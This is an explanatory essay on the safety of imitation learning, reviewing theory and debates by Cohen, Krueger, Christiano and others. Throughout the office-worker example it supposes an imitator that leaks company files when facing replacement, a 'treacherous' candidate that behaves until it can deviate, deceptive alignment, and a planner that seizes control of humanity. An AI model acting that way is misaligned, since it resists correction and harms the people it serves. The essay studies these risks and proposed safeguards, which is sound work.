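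Many robot systems round continuous actions to a finite list of values, which is called quantization. For example, rounding steering commands to the nearest degree lets a model built to predict words predict steering instead. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) find that the extra loss from accumulated rounding errors grows only as a power of the horizon if the environment is stable and the rounded policy is smooth, meaning that similar situations lead to similar probabilities for each action.

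More data does not remove the rounding error, because the robot still carries out rounded commands. Some systems learn their list of representative actions from the demonstrations, but dividing each range into fixed bins is safer. Cao and Xie show that a learned list can have a small average rounding error on the demonstrator's data, which hides a serious fault as the 1% error on the first decision did, and still break the smoothness condition. That can lead to large losses.

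The office system chooses words, so the trouble with continuous actions hardly affects it.

### When no candidate matches the demonstrator

Realizability is a problem for the office system because no network is likely to represent the worker's exact policy, which depends on phone calls, memories and moods. Learning theorists call this misspecification. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study how close training comes to the best policy the network can represent in such cases.

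With the usual penalty, training may select a candidate much further from the demonstrator than the best one. In some constructed cases, the best candidate is at a squared Hellinger distance of at most d from the demonstrator, while the selected one is at a distance of the order of Td, capped at the maximum possible distance. The distance therefore depends on the horizon T, which it did not under realizability.

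An example with two candidates shows how this can happen. Suppose the office worker never varies and each episode has 1,000 decisions. Candidate A copies her perfectly except during takeover bids, which occur in one episode in 10,000. In those episodes it gives each of her actions a probability of only 0.7%. Candidate B gives each of her actions a probability of 99.96% in every episode. A's penalty is about 5 per decision during a takeover bid, or 5,000 for the episode, which averages 0.5 over all episodes. B's is 0.0004 per decision, or 0.4 per episode. Training therefore selects B, although B departs from the worker in 33% of episodes and A in only 0.01%. The squared Hellinger distance from the worker is about 0.36 for B and 0.0002 for A.

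Whether B is a bad choice depends on how much each kind of error matters. Someone who fears one total failure more than thousands of small slips might prefer B too. But anyone relying on the horizon-free bound would wrongly expect the distance to be tiny.

Rohatgi and colleagues note that a better method could in principle avoid this. A known statistical estimator gets within a constant factor of the best candidate regardless of the horizon, but it is impractical to compute. Any method that adds up a separate penalty for each decision can be worse than the best candidate by a factor proportional to T. They modify the usual penalty so that the factor is never much larger than T, but the modification requires the demonstrator's own action probabilities at each step, which a human can't supply. They also show, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that no efficient algorithm can do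 far better in general, even for quite simple models.

These are again worst cases, and large networks may approximate their demonstrators closely enough to keep the amplification small. But for imitators of people, misspecification seems a more serious limit than the quadratic bound, since people surely violate the assumption that removes the factor of T.

### Why long action sequences help robots

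Robots trained by imitation often do best when they carry out several predicted actions before using new camera images. A common explanation is that fewer decisions give errors fewer chances to compound. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (August 2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, suspected that memory was the main reason. Human demonstrators remember what they have just done, while a typical robot policy receives only the last one or two camera frames. If the demonstrator paused briefly before gripping, those frames don't show how long the robot has already paused.

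Zeng and colleagues trained diffusion policies that saw two frames and predicted 15 actions, then varied how many of those actions the robot carried out before looking again. The four simulated tasks were attaching a table leg, pushing a T-shaped block, inserting a gear and doing kitchen chores. An intermediate number of actions worked best when the demonstrators were human, but a single action worked best in every task when the demonstrators used no memory beyond what the policy could see. When they added hidden pauses and repeated alignment movements to the program that demonstrated the table-leg task, the advantage of longer sequences returned.

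They tested compounding error directly on the table-leg task by varying the number of demonstrations from 100 to 1,000. More demonstrations cover more of the situations that a faulty policy gets into, so if long action sequences helped mainly because of compounding error, their advantage should shrink as the data grow. With 100 demonstrations from the memoryless program, the best sequence length was four actions. From 200 demonstrations upwards, the best length changed little. They also added three rounds of 40 corrections each, taken from points where the policy had failed. These corrections slightly favoured shorter sequences when the demonstrator was memoryless and made no noticeable difference when it had hidden memory.

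Giving the policy more past frames had a much larger effect. With 16 or 20 frames, the best number of actions fell to one or two. After training on 1,000 demonstrations with hidden pauses, the best of these policies succeeded 93.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the best policy with two frames. The same pattern appeared on two physical tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding paper into a small bag, although each setting had only 20 trials.

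Zeng and colleagues conclude that compounding error is usually a secondary reason to use long sequences. Their evidence is good on the table-leg task but thinner elsewhere, because they tried the extra data and corrections only on that task. The evidence is also about the best sequence length, so it doesn't show that compounding error does little harm overall. They acknowledge that earlier researchers found long sequences useful even with a memoryless demonstrator, but suggest that those researchers had too little data or a demonstrator that failed too often.

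A policy with two frames of memory cannot represent a demonstrator who remembers more, so this is a case of misspecification. It made some of the robots hover over the table leg, approaching it repeatedly without ever gripping it. Each approach was a good imitation of something the demonstrator did, but the policy had no way to detect that it had already done it. An observer could mistake this behaviour for a preference for avoiding the leg.

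### What the bounds average over

The error rate e is an average over the situations the demonstrator encounters. The Hellinger distance compares the episodes that she and the imitator would produce under the recording conditions. The cost bounds limit the expected total cost over such episodes. None of these quantities has a term for what the imitator's actions tend to bring about.

Two office systems could both have an error rate of 0.00001 on the situations the worker encounters. One occasionally sends an email to the wrong Peter. The other copies her perfectly except that, in one episode in 100, its first decision is to open the company's files to an outside account. The same bound of ten lost steps applies to both. The bound holds for any cost between 0 and 1, so it limits the second system's average harm, but we can't use it to tell which system we have.

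If the second system opens the files only when someone plans to replace it, and no such plan arises under the conditions that produced the record, then its error rate on the worker's situations and its Hellinger distance from her are both zero.

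## Imitators that ask the demonstrator when unsure

The company's recordings of the office worker don't show what she would do in a situation that didn't come up during recording, but if it comes up later, someone can ask her. Online imitation learning relies on such answers. In DAgger, the best-known method, the worker marks what she would have done at every step, and the next imitator learns from her answers. A more cautious learner decides for itself when to ask, and a proof about this learner bears directly on whether an imitator can acquire new goals.

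### Learning from the imitator's own mistakes

DAgger's first imitators make many mistakes that later ones won't repeat, so Ross and colleagues let the demonstrator make some of the decisions in the early rounds. After the last round, the designers test the imitators and keep the best one.

The guarantee depends on the learner's regret. The loss in a round is how often that round's imitator disagrees with the worker in the situations the imitator got into. Regret is the average loss over all rounds minus the average loss of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. A learner is called no-regret if its regret shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. For suitable loss functions, retraining on all the data so far achieves this.

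Suppose the best single policy would have disagreed with the worker on 0.1% of decisions, and regret has fallen to 0.05%. The imitators then disagreed with her on 0.15% of decisions on average, so at least one disagreed on at most 0.15%. This error rate covers situations that imitator got into itself, so it can't be measured from recordings alone. If the worker can always repair a wrong action at an added cost of at most 3, this imitator's expected extra cost over 1,000 decisions is at most 3 × 1,000 × 0.0015, or 4.5.

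The proof requires the number of rounds to grow at least roughly in proportion to episode length. In *Improved Policy Optimization for Online Imitation Learning*, Lavington, Vaswani and Schmidt (2022) proved a stronger result for learners that can represent the demonstrator's policy. For these learners, DAgger's total regret stays below a fixed amount however many rounds it runs, under weaker conditions on the loss function.

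Ross and colleagues needed far fewer rounds in practice. They trained a program to steer a kart around a track that floats in space, with one lap of new data per round. After 15 rounds, DAgger's imitator never fell off. An imitator trained only on a human's laps did not improve with more data, because most of the laps were alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. In a Super Mario game, the demonstrator was a planning program that could simulate the results of its moves. It always jumped over obstacles from a good distance, so an imitator trained on its play alone often got stuck against one. DAgger's imitators got stuck too, but they then learned from the planner's answers how to get free. The gain was small in a handwriting task, where an early mistake affects later decisions only through the previous letter. Accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5% of characters.

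DAgger needs an environment that restarts, because every round begins new episodes. In the racing game, the program puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track. But if the office system opens the company's files to an outsider during the third round, the outsider will still have them after the worker marks the decision as wrong, even though the next imitator will probably not repeat it. If the system would open the files only when someone plans to replace it, and no such plan comes up in any round, the worker's answers won't reveal the problem, just as the recordings didn't.

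### Acting only where the plausible candidates agree

Cohen and colleagues designed their learner for an environment that never restarts, even for training. At each step, the learner either acts or lets the demonstrator act. It is Bayesian and assigns weights to a finite or countable list of policies the demonstrator might be following. It updates these weights only when she acts, so its own actions don't count as evidence about her.

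Each decision takes three steps:

1. The learner ranks the candidates by posterior weight. A candidate belongs to the "top set" if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. The designers choose α, a number between 0 and 1.
2. For each action, the learner finds the lowest probability that any candidate in the top set gives it. The imitator takes that action with that probability.
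3. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the leftover probability, written θ, the imitator asks the demonstrator, and she chooses the action.

Suppose there are three candidates for how the office worker answers a certain kind of invitation, and α is 0.1:

| Candidate | Posterior weight | Accepts | Declines | In the top set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 90% | 10% | Yes |
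| Y | 35% | 70% | 30% | Yes |
| Z | 5% | 20% | 80% | No |
| Lowest in the top set | | 70% | 10% | |

The imitator accepts with probability 70%, declines with probability 10% and asks with probability 20%. If it asks and she declines, the weights become 29% for X, 51% for Y and 20% for Z. Z then joins the top set, and for the next such invitation the lowest probabilities in the set are 20% for accepting and 10% for declining. One surprising answer has therefore raised the imitator's probability of asking from 20% to 70%. With α at 0.01, Z would have been in the top set from the start.

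The rule is most useful against a treacherous hypothesis, meaning a candidate that predicts the demonstrator correctly until a wrong prediction would serve some other goal. Suppose one such candidate matches the worker on every ordinary decision but predicts that she will open the company's files to an outsider once someone plans to replace the system. It has 99% of the weight, and her true policy has 1%. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages its candidates' predictions by weight, so it would open the files 99% of the time when such a plan came up.

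With α at 0.001, the true policy is in the top set. It assigns zero probability to opening the files, and the treacherous hypothesis assigns zero probability to anything else. The lowest probability in the top set is therefore zero for every action, so the imitator is certain to ask. The worker keeps the files closed, and the treacherous hypothesis loses all its weight because it gave that action zero probability. If the designers had set α at 0.05, the true policy would have been outside the top set and the imitator would have opened the files.

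### The travel agent's clients

Cohen and colleagues tested the learner on a simulated version of their travel agent, who picks restaurants for three clients. For each request, she makes four yes-or-no choices: whether the restaurant should have many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and an Instagram-friendly look. She says yes to each with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. That gives 3^12, or 531,441, candidate policies, and hers is one of them. A client quits if some other set of probabilities explains the recommendations more than 100 times better than the set the client wants.

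The simulation ran for 32,768 steps with α set to 10^−14. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked for help an average of 486.75 ± 52.63 times per run, and no client quit. Clients made no request on most steps, so the imitator asked for help with roughly 4% of the requests.

This α makes the imitator cautious. About 1,000 steps into one run, the leading candidate gave one combination of choices a 22% probability for the second client, while a rival with about one four-millionth of the leader's weight gave it 11%. The imitator used 11% because the rival was still in the top set.

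This test was easy in one important respect, because every candidate used the same probabilities for a given client throughout, so none could behave normally for 10,000 steps and then deviate. The test shows that the learner can ask few questions when it has a suitable list of candidates, but not how many it would need to ask if the list included treacherous hypotheses.

### What Cohen and colleagues prove

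The guarantees use two more symbols. The prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy is w, and |A| is the number of available actions. Most of the bounds contain the same combination of these with α:

s = |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³.

Theorem 1 limits the asking. If θ is the probability of asking at each step, then over the imitator's whole life

expected sum of θ³ ≤ s.

The imitator may go on asking forever, but less and less often. For example, if it asked with probability 1/√t at step t, the cubes of these probabilities would add up to about 2.6, and it would ask about 200 times in the first 10,000 steps and 2,000 times in the first million. The theorem implies that the expected number of questions in t steps is at most s^(1/3) × t^(2/3), so when the number of steps grows 1,000-fold, this bound grows only 100-fold.

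The cubes arise because the imitator sees the demonstrator's decision only when it asks. Cohen and colleagues first show that for a learner that sees every decision, the squared disagreement within its top set has a finite expected sum. Their imitator asks with probability θ, which multiplies the square by another θ.

Theorem 2 concerns the true policy's place in the top set:

probability that the true policy is in the top set at every step ≥ 1 − α/w.

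The proof relies on the fact that the reciprocal of the true policy's posterior weight does not rise on average as answers come in. For example, if two candidates have equal weight, and the true one accepts 90% of invitations while the other accepts 50%, the reciprocal of the true one's weight is 2. The demonstrator has a 90% chance of accepting the next invitation, which would raise the weight to 64% and lower the reciprocal to 1.56, and a 10% chance of declining, which would lower the weight to 17% and raise the reciprocal to 6. The average is still 2. A positive quantity that never rises on average has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching ten times its starting value, just as a gambler who starts with £100 in a fair game has at most a 10% chance of ever holding £1,000. With w = 0.01 and α = 0.001, the reciprocal starts at 100, and the true policy can't leave the top set unless the reciprocal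 reaches 1,000, which has at most a 10% chance of happening.

The other theorems describe what happens while the true policy stays in the top set. Theorem 3 is about the probabilities with which the imitator picks actions itself. At each step, add up the differences between these and the demonstrator's probabilities over all actions, and call the total D. Then

expected sum of D³ ≤ s / (1 − α/w).

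This follows almost directly from Theorem 1. The imitator's own probability for an action is the lowest in a set that includes the true policy's, so it is never higher than the demonstrator's. The shortfalls over all actions therefore add up to exactly θ. In the invitation example, if Y is the true policy, the imitator accepts on its own 70% of the time, as it should, but declines on its own only 10% of the time instead of 30%. The shortfall is 20 percentage points, which equals the chance of asking.

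Theorem 4 compares whole histories of t steps. The KL divergence from the imitator's histories to the demonstrator's is at most

s^(1/3) × t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w)² + ln(1/(1 − α/w)).

A finite bound in this direction is useful to someone worried about novel goals because it rules out anything the demonstrator would never do. The divergence per step shrinks towards zero as the imitator runs for longer, but the bound on the total divergence keeps growing.

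Theorem 4 and the last theorem, on rare events, also require the environment and the demonstrator to be "fair", meaning that neither reacts to whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose an action. An office might not meet this condition. A client who can tell which emails come from the system may answer them differently, and the worker may become careless once she knows that software is handling most of her mail.

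### How unlikely events stay unlikely

While the true policy is in the top set, no new behaviour can enter. Let d be the demonstrator's probability of some action. The imitator chooses the action itself with a probability of at most d. It asks with probability θ, and the demonstrator then chooses the action with probability d. Altogether,

imitator's probability of the action ≤ (1 + θ) × d.

If the worker would never open the files in some situation, d is zero, so the imitator's probability is zero too. If d is one in a million, the imitator's probability is at most two in a million, even if it is nearly certain to ask. This limit holds even if the other candidates in the top set have almost all the weight and contain planners with any goals.

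An event such as a leak usually depends on many decisions, and these factors multiply over a history. Theorem 1 limits θ only on average, so a very rare event might coincide with an unusually long run of questions. Theorem 5 allows for this. Let q be the probability of the event over t steps if the demonstrator acts throughout. Let p be the probability, when the imitator runs instead, that the event happens and the true policy is always in the top set. Then

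p ≤ t²s / [ln(t²s/27q) − 3 ln ln(1 + (t²s/q)^(1/3)/3)]³.

The bound on p goes to zero as q does, but extremely slowly. The proof also gives a simpler inequality, useful for checking numbers: q ≥ p × exp(−(t²s/p)^(1/3)).

The following figures come from putting numbers into the paper's formulas and do not appear in the paper itself. With two actions, α = 0.001, w = 0.01 and 1,000 decisions, s is about 4.8 trillion and t²s is about 4.8 × 10^18, whose cube root is about 1.69 million.

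For an event that the demonstrator would cause with a probability of one in a billion, Theorem 5 gives an upper limit of about 35 trillion on the imitator's probability. No probability exceeds one, so this limit is of no use to the company. Setting p = 1 in the simpler inequality shows that the limit drops below one only when the demonstrator's probability is smaller than exp(−1.69 million), which is about one in 10^734,000. For the limit to reach 1%, the demonstrator's probability must be smaller than about one in 10^3,400,000. For comparison, the chance of 1,000 fair coins all landing heads is about one in 10^301.

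That coin figure is also an upper bound. Since θ never exceeds one, each decision can at most double the probability of a history, so 1,000 decisions multiply it by at most 2^1,000, or about 10^301. With these values of α and w, this bound is tighter than Theorem 5's until the imitator has made about 14 trillion decisions. Theorem 1's limit is also loose. An imitator that asked about every decision would stay within it for 4.8 trillion decisions, or about 190 million years at the office worker's pace.

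Even the doubling argument is too pessimistic for a mostly predictable demonstrator. If the worker always does the same thing in some situation and her policy is in the top set, the imitator also gives every other action zero probability, so it can't make any history more likely at that decision. Only decisions she leaves to chance can raise the probability, each by a factor of at most two. If an episode has at most ten of those, including the one on which the bad event depends, the imitator makes the event at most 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely. An event with a one-in-a-billion chance under the demonstrator then has at most about a one-in-a-million chance under the imitator.

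None of these limits account for the chance that the true policy drops out of the top set. That chance can be as high as 10% when α = 0.001 and w = 0.01, so if the worker would not open the files under any circumstances, the imitator's chance of ever opening them is at most 10%. Lowering α to 10^−8 reduces this bound to one in a million, but it also multiplies s by 10^15, which raises the limit on asking by the same factor.

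The toy experiment suggests that the learner does far better than the theorems guarantee. If all 531,441 candidates start with equal weight, Theorem 1 allows the sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities to reach about 2 × 10^50. In the experiment, that sum can hardly have averaged more than about 487, the number of questions asked. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the forum post about the paper, Cohen and his co-authors wrote that much tighter bounds should be possible. One commenter wanted the imitator's chance of catastrophe to be at most 1 + ε times the demonstrator's, for a small ε that the designers could choose. Cohen thought the approach could achieve this but hadn't proved it, and he was 75% confident that the weakness lay in the proof technique, not the algorithm.

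### What the guarantee requires

Cohen and colleagues name three weaknesses. The first is realizability, since they concede that a computer model of a real demonstrator will always be somewhat wrong. They think a close enough candidate would plausibly do, so that if the best approximation rarely causes a certain bad event, the imitator will rarely cause it either, but they leave the proof to others. Without that proof, the argument about files the worker would never open fails at the first step, because the imitator's probability is only guaranteed to stay below those of candidates in the top set. If those candidates are all slightly wrong about her, they could all be wrong at the same moment.

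The second is choosing α. It should be a few orders of magnitude below w, but the designers don't know w because they don't know which candidate is true. If they set α too high, the true policy may drop out of the top set. If they set it too low, the imitator may ask so often that it saves the worker no time. The paper offers no general guidance because the right choice depends entirely on the prior.

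The third weakness is that the bounds worsen quickly as w shrinks. If the designers keep α at a fixed fraction of w, s grows in proportion to 1/w⁴, so a true policy with a tenth of the prior weight makes the limit in Theorem 1 about 10,000 times larger. This matters a great deal if w is astronomically small for a real person, as it may well be.

A better proof might improve on the fourth power, but a commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* described a case where any safe learner needs about 1/w questions. There are N equally weighted candidates, one of them true, and N decisions. On most of the decisions, a single wrong candidate disagrees with all the others, and it's a different one each time. On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the wrong candidates agree on a catastrophic action and only the true one disagrees. Every decision looks the same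 to the learner, with N − 1 candidates against one, so it has to ask every time. Cohen agreed with the conclusion and added that his own bound was worse, though he found the case preposterous as a picture of the real world.

He reasoned that most wrong candidates would make mistakes early on. The paper makes a similar argument informally. The imitator could begin by asking about a long run of decisions, and the designers could treat the weights at the end of the run as the new prior. If each answer ruled out half of the remaining weight, 30 answers could raise the true policy's weight from about one in a billion to nearly one. This would work well against candidates that predict the worker badly, but not against those that agree with her throughout the run, as a treacherous hypothesis would.

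The method also needs a demonstrator who is available to answer. In the office example, someone checks the system only after every 1,000 decisions, but this imitator would need to be able to interrupt the worker before any of them. But asking helps greatly when the imitator's actions lead to a situation the worker has never faced, because she makes the decision herself and nobody has to guess what she would have done.

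In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) later studied more generally how far asking can prevent disasters. They give each round a probability of avoiding catastrophe and try to maximize the product over all rounds. Small risks compound, since a 99.9% chance of safety in each of 1,000 rounds leaves only a 37% chance of surviving all of them. They show that, in general, an algorithm must either ask its mentor constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that an ordinary online learner could learn when mistakes are harmless, their algorithm's regret and its rate of asking both approach zero over time.

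That result is encouraging for imitators because it ties safety to how learnable the mentor is. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to agents that also try to earn as much reward as possible. They mostly follow a standard learning algorithm but ask for help in unfamiliar situations, and the share of decisions on which they ask shrinks towards zero. Such an agent has its own objective, so the guarantee covers how much reward it earns, not whether it acts as its mentor would.

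## The view that copying planners builds planners

Suppose a client asks the office worker to arrange a conference in a city where her company has never done business. She works backwards from the date to a venue, a budget and the people she has to email first. Her two-year record contains nothing like this, so a system that only looked up similar emails would predict her next steps badly. A system that predicted them well would have to do something like her planning. Some people therefore expect any good imitator of humans to contain a planner, and they worry about what the planner would aim at.

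In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger (2019) argues that a flexible model that learns to imitate human decisions, and that prefers simple explanations, should closely approximate the process behind those decisions, which includes planning. The approximation probably won't be exact, so the model might plan for aims other than the human's and seek things that are useful for almost any aim, such as money or continued operation. For example, the human might plan only a limited number of steps ahead, or want only a limited amount of something, and the model might learn to plan without that limit.

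The argument applies to any demonstrator whose decisions come from long-range planning, including a computer program. Krueger also gives three reasons the argument might fail. The human may rely on context that the model can't see, so what the model learns may look quite unlike her planning. The model's approximation may be close enough for its mistakes to be harmless. Designers could choose a family of models that excludes planners. He says he is very unsure how much the problem matters.

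Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made a similar point in a January 2023 tweet that Cohen and Hutter quote. If a system can simulate a human reasoning from ends to means, he wrote, then the ability to reason that way is somewhere in it. A commenter on his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* took him to mean that predicting human text at a human level requires human-level thinking, and that such thinking is dangerous. The claim about ability is much easier to accept than the claim about danger.

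### Borrowed goals

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave imitation learning as an example of how an AI could act without being goal-directed. Wei Dai objected that if the demonstrator pursues goals, an imitator must do the same sort of computation she does to predict her in a new situation, which makes it goal-directed too. An imitator that couldn't do this would be more of a tool than an agent.

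Shah replied that humans are not entirely goal-directed, so their imitators wouldn't be either. He also thought a borrowed goal was different from a goal of one's own. If he gave up goal X for goal Y and his AI assistant then did the same, in his view the assistant had never really been directed at X. When another participant asked whether he meant the trained network alone or the network with continued training, Shah said he meant the latter. He accepted that a frozen network trained while he pursued X would probably go on pursuing X, unless it had also learned how he decides to switch.

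Suppose an office worker spends two years courting a client, and then her company announces that it is dropping him. A perfect copy of her policy would stop courting him, because her policy also determines what she does after the announcement. A network that had learned only to keep this client happy would continue courting him. Although the network learned that goal from her, the goal would be novel because she would no longer pursue it in the same circumstances.

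Shah expected an imitator to be less inclined than a human to gather resources for itself, if it could tell when it was unsure. When it met a resource the human had never seen, it would look for more evidence of what she would do, like a learner that asks for help. But he conceded that ordinary imitation methods would instead extrapolate somehow, so the system might take the new resource, leave it alone or burn it.

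### Planning upstream and downstream of imitation

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, distinguishes two ways a system can both plan and imitate. Planning is downstream of imitation if the system plans because the people it copies plan, and upstream if planning produces the imitation. The office system's planning is downstream if it compares three conference venues because the worker would. There is upstream planning if some part of the system searches for whatever computation will best predict her next email.

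A downstream planner gets its goal from the demonstrator, so the danger is that it copies her badly. An upstream planner has its own objective from the start, even if only to predict well. Christiano expects most real systems to be messier than either extreme.

He agrees that enough training on human thought would eventually produce an upstream planner that works out how to imitate people. The open question for him is whether one with the wrong objective would appear before or after AI systems became superhuman. He thought existing language models looked downstream, because the easiest way to get them to plan was to have them imitate a person planning, rather than to find a text whose next words they could predict only by solving a hard problem. He counted each stronger model of this kind as weak evidence that the change to upstream planning would come later. The leading models now also learn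 from reward, so they no longer provide a clean test.

Another participant argued that the change would come once accurate copying required understanding why people are as they are. A complete description of a brain is long, so a learner that prefers short descriptions gives it little prior weight. A model that was an agent with a broad understanding of the world might be shorter, because it could infer much about brains from their evolutionary history. Someone else replied that brevity may be the wrong test, because a short program can find good answers by searching for a long time, but a network does only a limited amount of computation for each output. They didn't agree on whether training favours short programs or fast ones.

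### The part that decides what to compute

Cohen and Hutter trace one argument about upstream planning to Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), which discusses "oracles", hypothetical AI systems that only answer questions. People had suggested that an oracle would need no goals. Yudkowsky answered that it would need them "in order to decide how to think", since it must choose what information to gather and which problem-solving strategies to try. A person who glances at a watch and says "7:30" doesn't seem to be pursuing a goal, but only because she already has the watch and the skills she needs.

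Cohen and Hutter restate the argument as it applies to imitators. To predict how the worker will answer a hard budget question, the system may have to break the question into parts and decide which to work on. The component that makes these decisions, the attention director, has the goal of predicting accurately. According to the argument, the best way to achieve most goals is to gain complete control over humanity and then devote all available resources to them. A capable attention director would therefore recognize this and try to take control.

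Cohen and Hutter object to the word "most". Control over humanity is useful mainly for long-term goals, and predicting the next email is a very short-term one. Their main reply concerns what the attention director would have to represent about its own effects. In order to choose between actions, it needs a model of what each would lead to, and they compare two:

- In Model N, the choice of what to compute affects the computation, and so the accuracy of the prediction. The model covers nothing that the choice causes after the computation ends.
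- In Model M, the choice also changes the physical state of a particular computer on Earth, and through it the rest of the world.

Both models give an attention director a detailed picture of the outside world, since predicting people requires one. Only Model M includes the effects of the director's own choices on that world. In past predictions, these choices never had a visible outside effect before the computation ended, because engineers build computers to prevent stray effects. Both models therefore fit the past equally well, and Cohen and Hutter expect the simpler one, Model N, to prevail. A director using Model N has no reason to look for ways to make the hardware affect its surroundings, so the first such effect, which would be evidence for Model M, is unlikely ever to occur.

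Cohen and Hutter argue that Model M adds something to a good model of the Earth, even though such a model already includes the computer. The Earth contains only the choice the attention director actually makes. To compare choices, a model must also give a result for the ones the director doesn't make, so it needs a rule for altering the computer's state to match each possible choice. Physics doesn't supply that rule, so including it makes the model longer.

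They don't estimate how much longer. For a system that already represents computers in detail, the extra rule might be short. The evidence also changes once the system is in use, because its emails affect what it reads next. These effects come after the computation that produced the email, so an attention director concerned only with the current prediction can ignore them. But if its goal also covered later predictions, it would have a reason to send emails that made clients more predictable, without needing hardware tricks. Cohen and Hutter's reply therefore seems to depend more on the goal being short-term than on Model N being simpler.

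*Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a forum post from April 2022, gives a reason to doubt that the goal would stay so confined. A smart enough predictor would know that its predictions influence the world once people use them, even if it had learned only from fixed data. The post acknowledges that the predictor need not act on this knowledge. But a general predictor makes thousands of decisions a second about what to compute, and training has shaped all of them to serve prediction. If it later gains the ability to hack its own hardware for more computing power, the natural extension would be to use that ability for prediction too. The post presents this as a default assumption, without confidence.

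A commenter replied that if part of a model gives up some accuracy now to make later predictions easier, it is making errors, and training weakens whatever produces errors. When the training data is fixed, those errors can't make later predictions easier, so nothing offsets the weakening. This is a good reply if the part acts this way during training. The author answered that a capable part would behave well until training ended, which is the argument for deceptive alignment.

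### Whether perfect planning is simpler than human planning

The argument that a downstream planner with the wrong goal could arise relies on simplicity. "Get the contract signed" is a shorter instruction than "try to get the contract signed as this worker would, including the follow-up calls she forgets". In the version that Cohen and Hutter answer, a learner finds that the simplest description of some recorded actions is that they are the best way to achieve something. In a similar context, it then does whatever best achieves that goal, which might include taking control of humanity. Krueger later confirmed that he was worried about superhuman planning, because he presumed that it would be simpler than human planning under most reasonable priors.

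Some arithmetic shows how quickly a record can overcome such a preference. Suppose each decision has one best route to the worker's goal, and she takes it 95% of the time. A rival candidate leaves out most of her lapses, which makes it shorter, and gives the best route a probability of 99%. Each time she takes the best route, the rival gains ln(0.99/0.95), or about 0.0412 nats, on the true policy. Each time she doesn't, it loses ln(0.05/0.01), or about 1.609 nats. The true policy's average gain per decision is

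0.05 × 1.609 − 0.95 × 0.0412 ≈ 0.041 nats.

After 1,000 decisions, this comes to about 41 nats, or 60 bits. If each extra bit of program length halves a candidate's prior weight, then 1,000 decisions cancel a rival's advantage of about 60 bits. Luck matters too, since she might lapse 43 times or 57 times instead of 50, which would move the total by about 17 bits. The table varies the rival and keeps the worker at 95%:

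| Rival's probability for the best route | Average gain for the true policy in 1,000 decisions | Decisions needed to cancel 60 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 1.7 bits | 34,400 |
| 97% | 8.3 bits | 7,200 |
| 99% | 60 bits | 1,000 |
| 99.9% | 213 bits | 280 |

The more a candidate's planning differs from the worker's, the faster it falls behind. A candidate that gave the best route a probability of 100% would be ruled out the first time she took another route. The candidate that gives it 99% falls behind by about 3,000 bits over the 50,000 decisions in her two-year record.

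A full description of one person's habits could easily be more than 3,000 bits longer than a description of an ideal planner. But a description can beat the ideal planner without being nearly that long. "Plan well, but miss the best route one time in 20" needs perhaps ten more bits to state the error rate, and its better predictions make up for those bits after about 170 decisions. Other corrections can follow as the record grows. Cohen and Hutter similarly argue that if a small change to an explanation would improve it, an advanced learner will probably make that change.

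This doesn't help when every recorded action was optimal. Suppose expense claims are so easy to file that the worker filed all 200 in the best possible way. "Act as she does" and "do whatever best gets the claim approved" then give the same probabilities to all 200 decisions, so the choice between them depends on the prior. They might differ only after the system receives an administrator's login, when the surest way to get a claim approved is to log in as the manager who approves it.

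Rare contexts raise a similar problem even if her planning is imperfect. If she takes the best route 95% of the time and a context came up only ten times, there is about a 60% chance that the record contains no lapse in that context, and such a record slightly favours the rival.

Cohen and Hutter answer that a learner has to model the whole record of demonstrations. A model in which the demonstrator acts like a human in most contexts and like a perfect planner in a few special ones would be "curiously cumbersome". This answer would not apply if every action in the record were optimal, but it is unclear how anyone could assemble such a record, since people generally can't tell which actions are optimal.

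Critics also say the argument switches between two meanings of competence. The first is careful, sensible work towards a goal, which resembles what people do and isn't dangerous. The second is taking over the world to be certain of achieving a goal, which is dangerous, but no person has behaved that way in any context.

The answer about cumbersome models is convincing if a single rule explains the worker's behaviour in every situation, because the mixed model would have to contain both that rule and an exception to it. The answer is weaker if the learner stores her behaviour as many separate habits. The goal "get the claim approved" might then replace a long list of habits about forms, which could make the mixed model the shorter one. It isn't obvious which case is closer to how a large network learns.

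The point about competence works against superhuman planners, which would write noticeably better emails than the worker and so be detectable long before any takeover. But it doesn't cover a candidate that plans exactly as well as she does and lacks one of her limits. That candidate makes the same mistakes she does, so her mistakes aren't evidence against it. It acts differently only when it could serve its goal by doing something she would refuse to do, which may never happen at work. The point is therefore weaker against Krueger's original example of a missing limit than against the superhuman version. Many human limits do show up in a record, though. If a worker stops chasing clients whenever she has met her sales target, her record will show that limit every quarter.

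Krueger called a similar reply about superhuman planners "a very good argument", but he wasn't sure how decisive it was. He was imagining a deep network, not a Bayesian learner. Networks often seem to find a general explanation suddenly and refine it later. A network might discover planning first, then learn to plan with human limits and shortcuts, leaving a dangerous period in between. If the system learns from recordings alone, it isn't acting during that period, so the danger is small unless training stops too early. With DAgger, however, partly trained imitators run the mailbox during training, so they could act during the dangerous period.

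### A plan needs a way to take effect

Yudkowsky's tweet is the source of what Cohen and Hutter call the rational subroutine argument. It holds that if an imitator contains a subroutine that can reason from ends to means, the subroutine will probably discover that gaining control over humans is the best way to achieve its ends, and then do so.

Cohen and Hutter reply that imitating people requires only human planning, which is fairly good but "a bit lazy", and not planning that would use every resource within reach. More fundamentally, the subroutine plans only for the goal and the list of actions it receives, and its plan, like the plan for manufacturing computers, has no effect until something carries it out.

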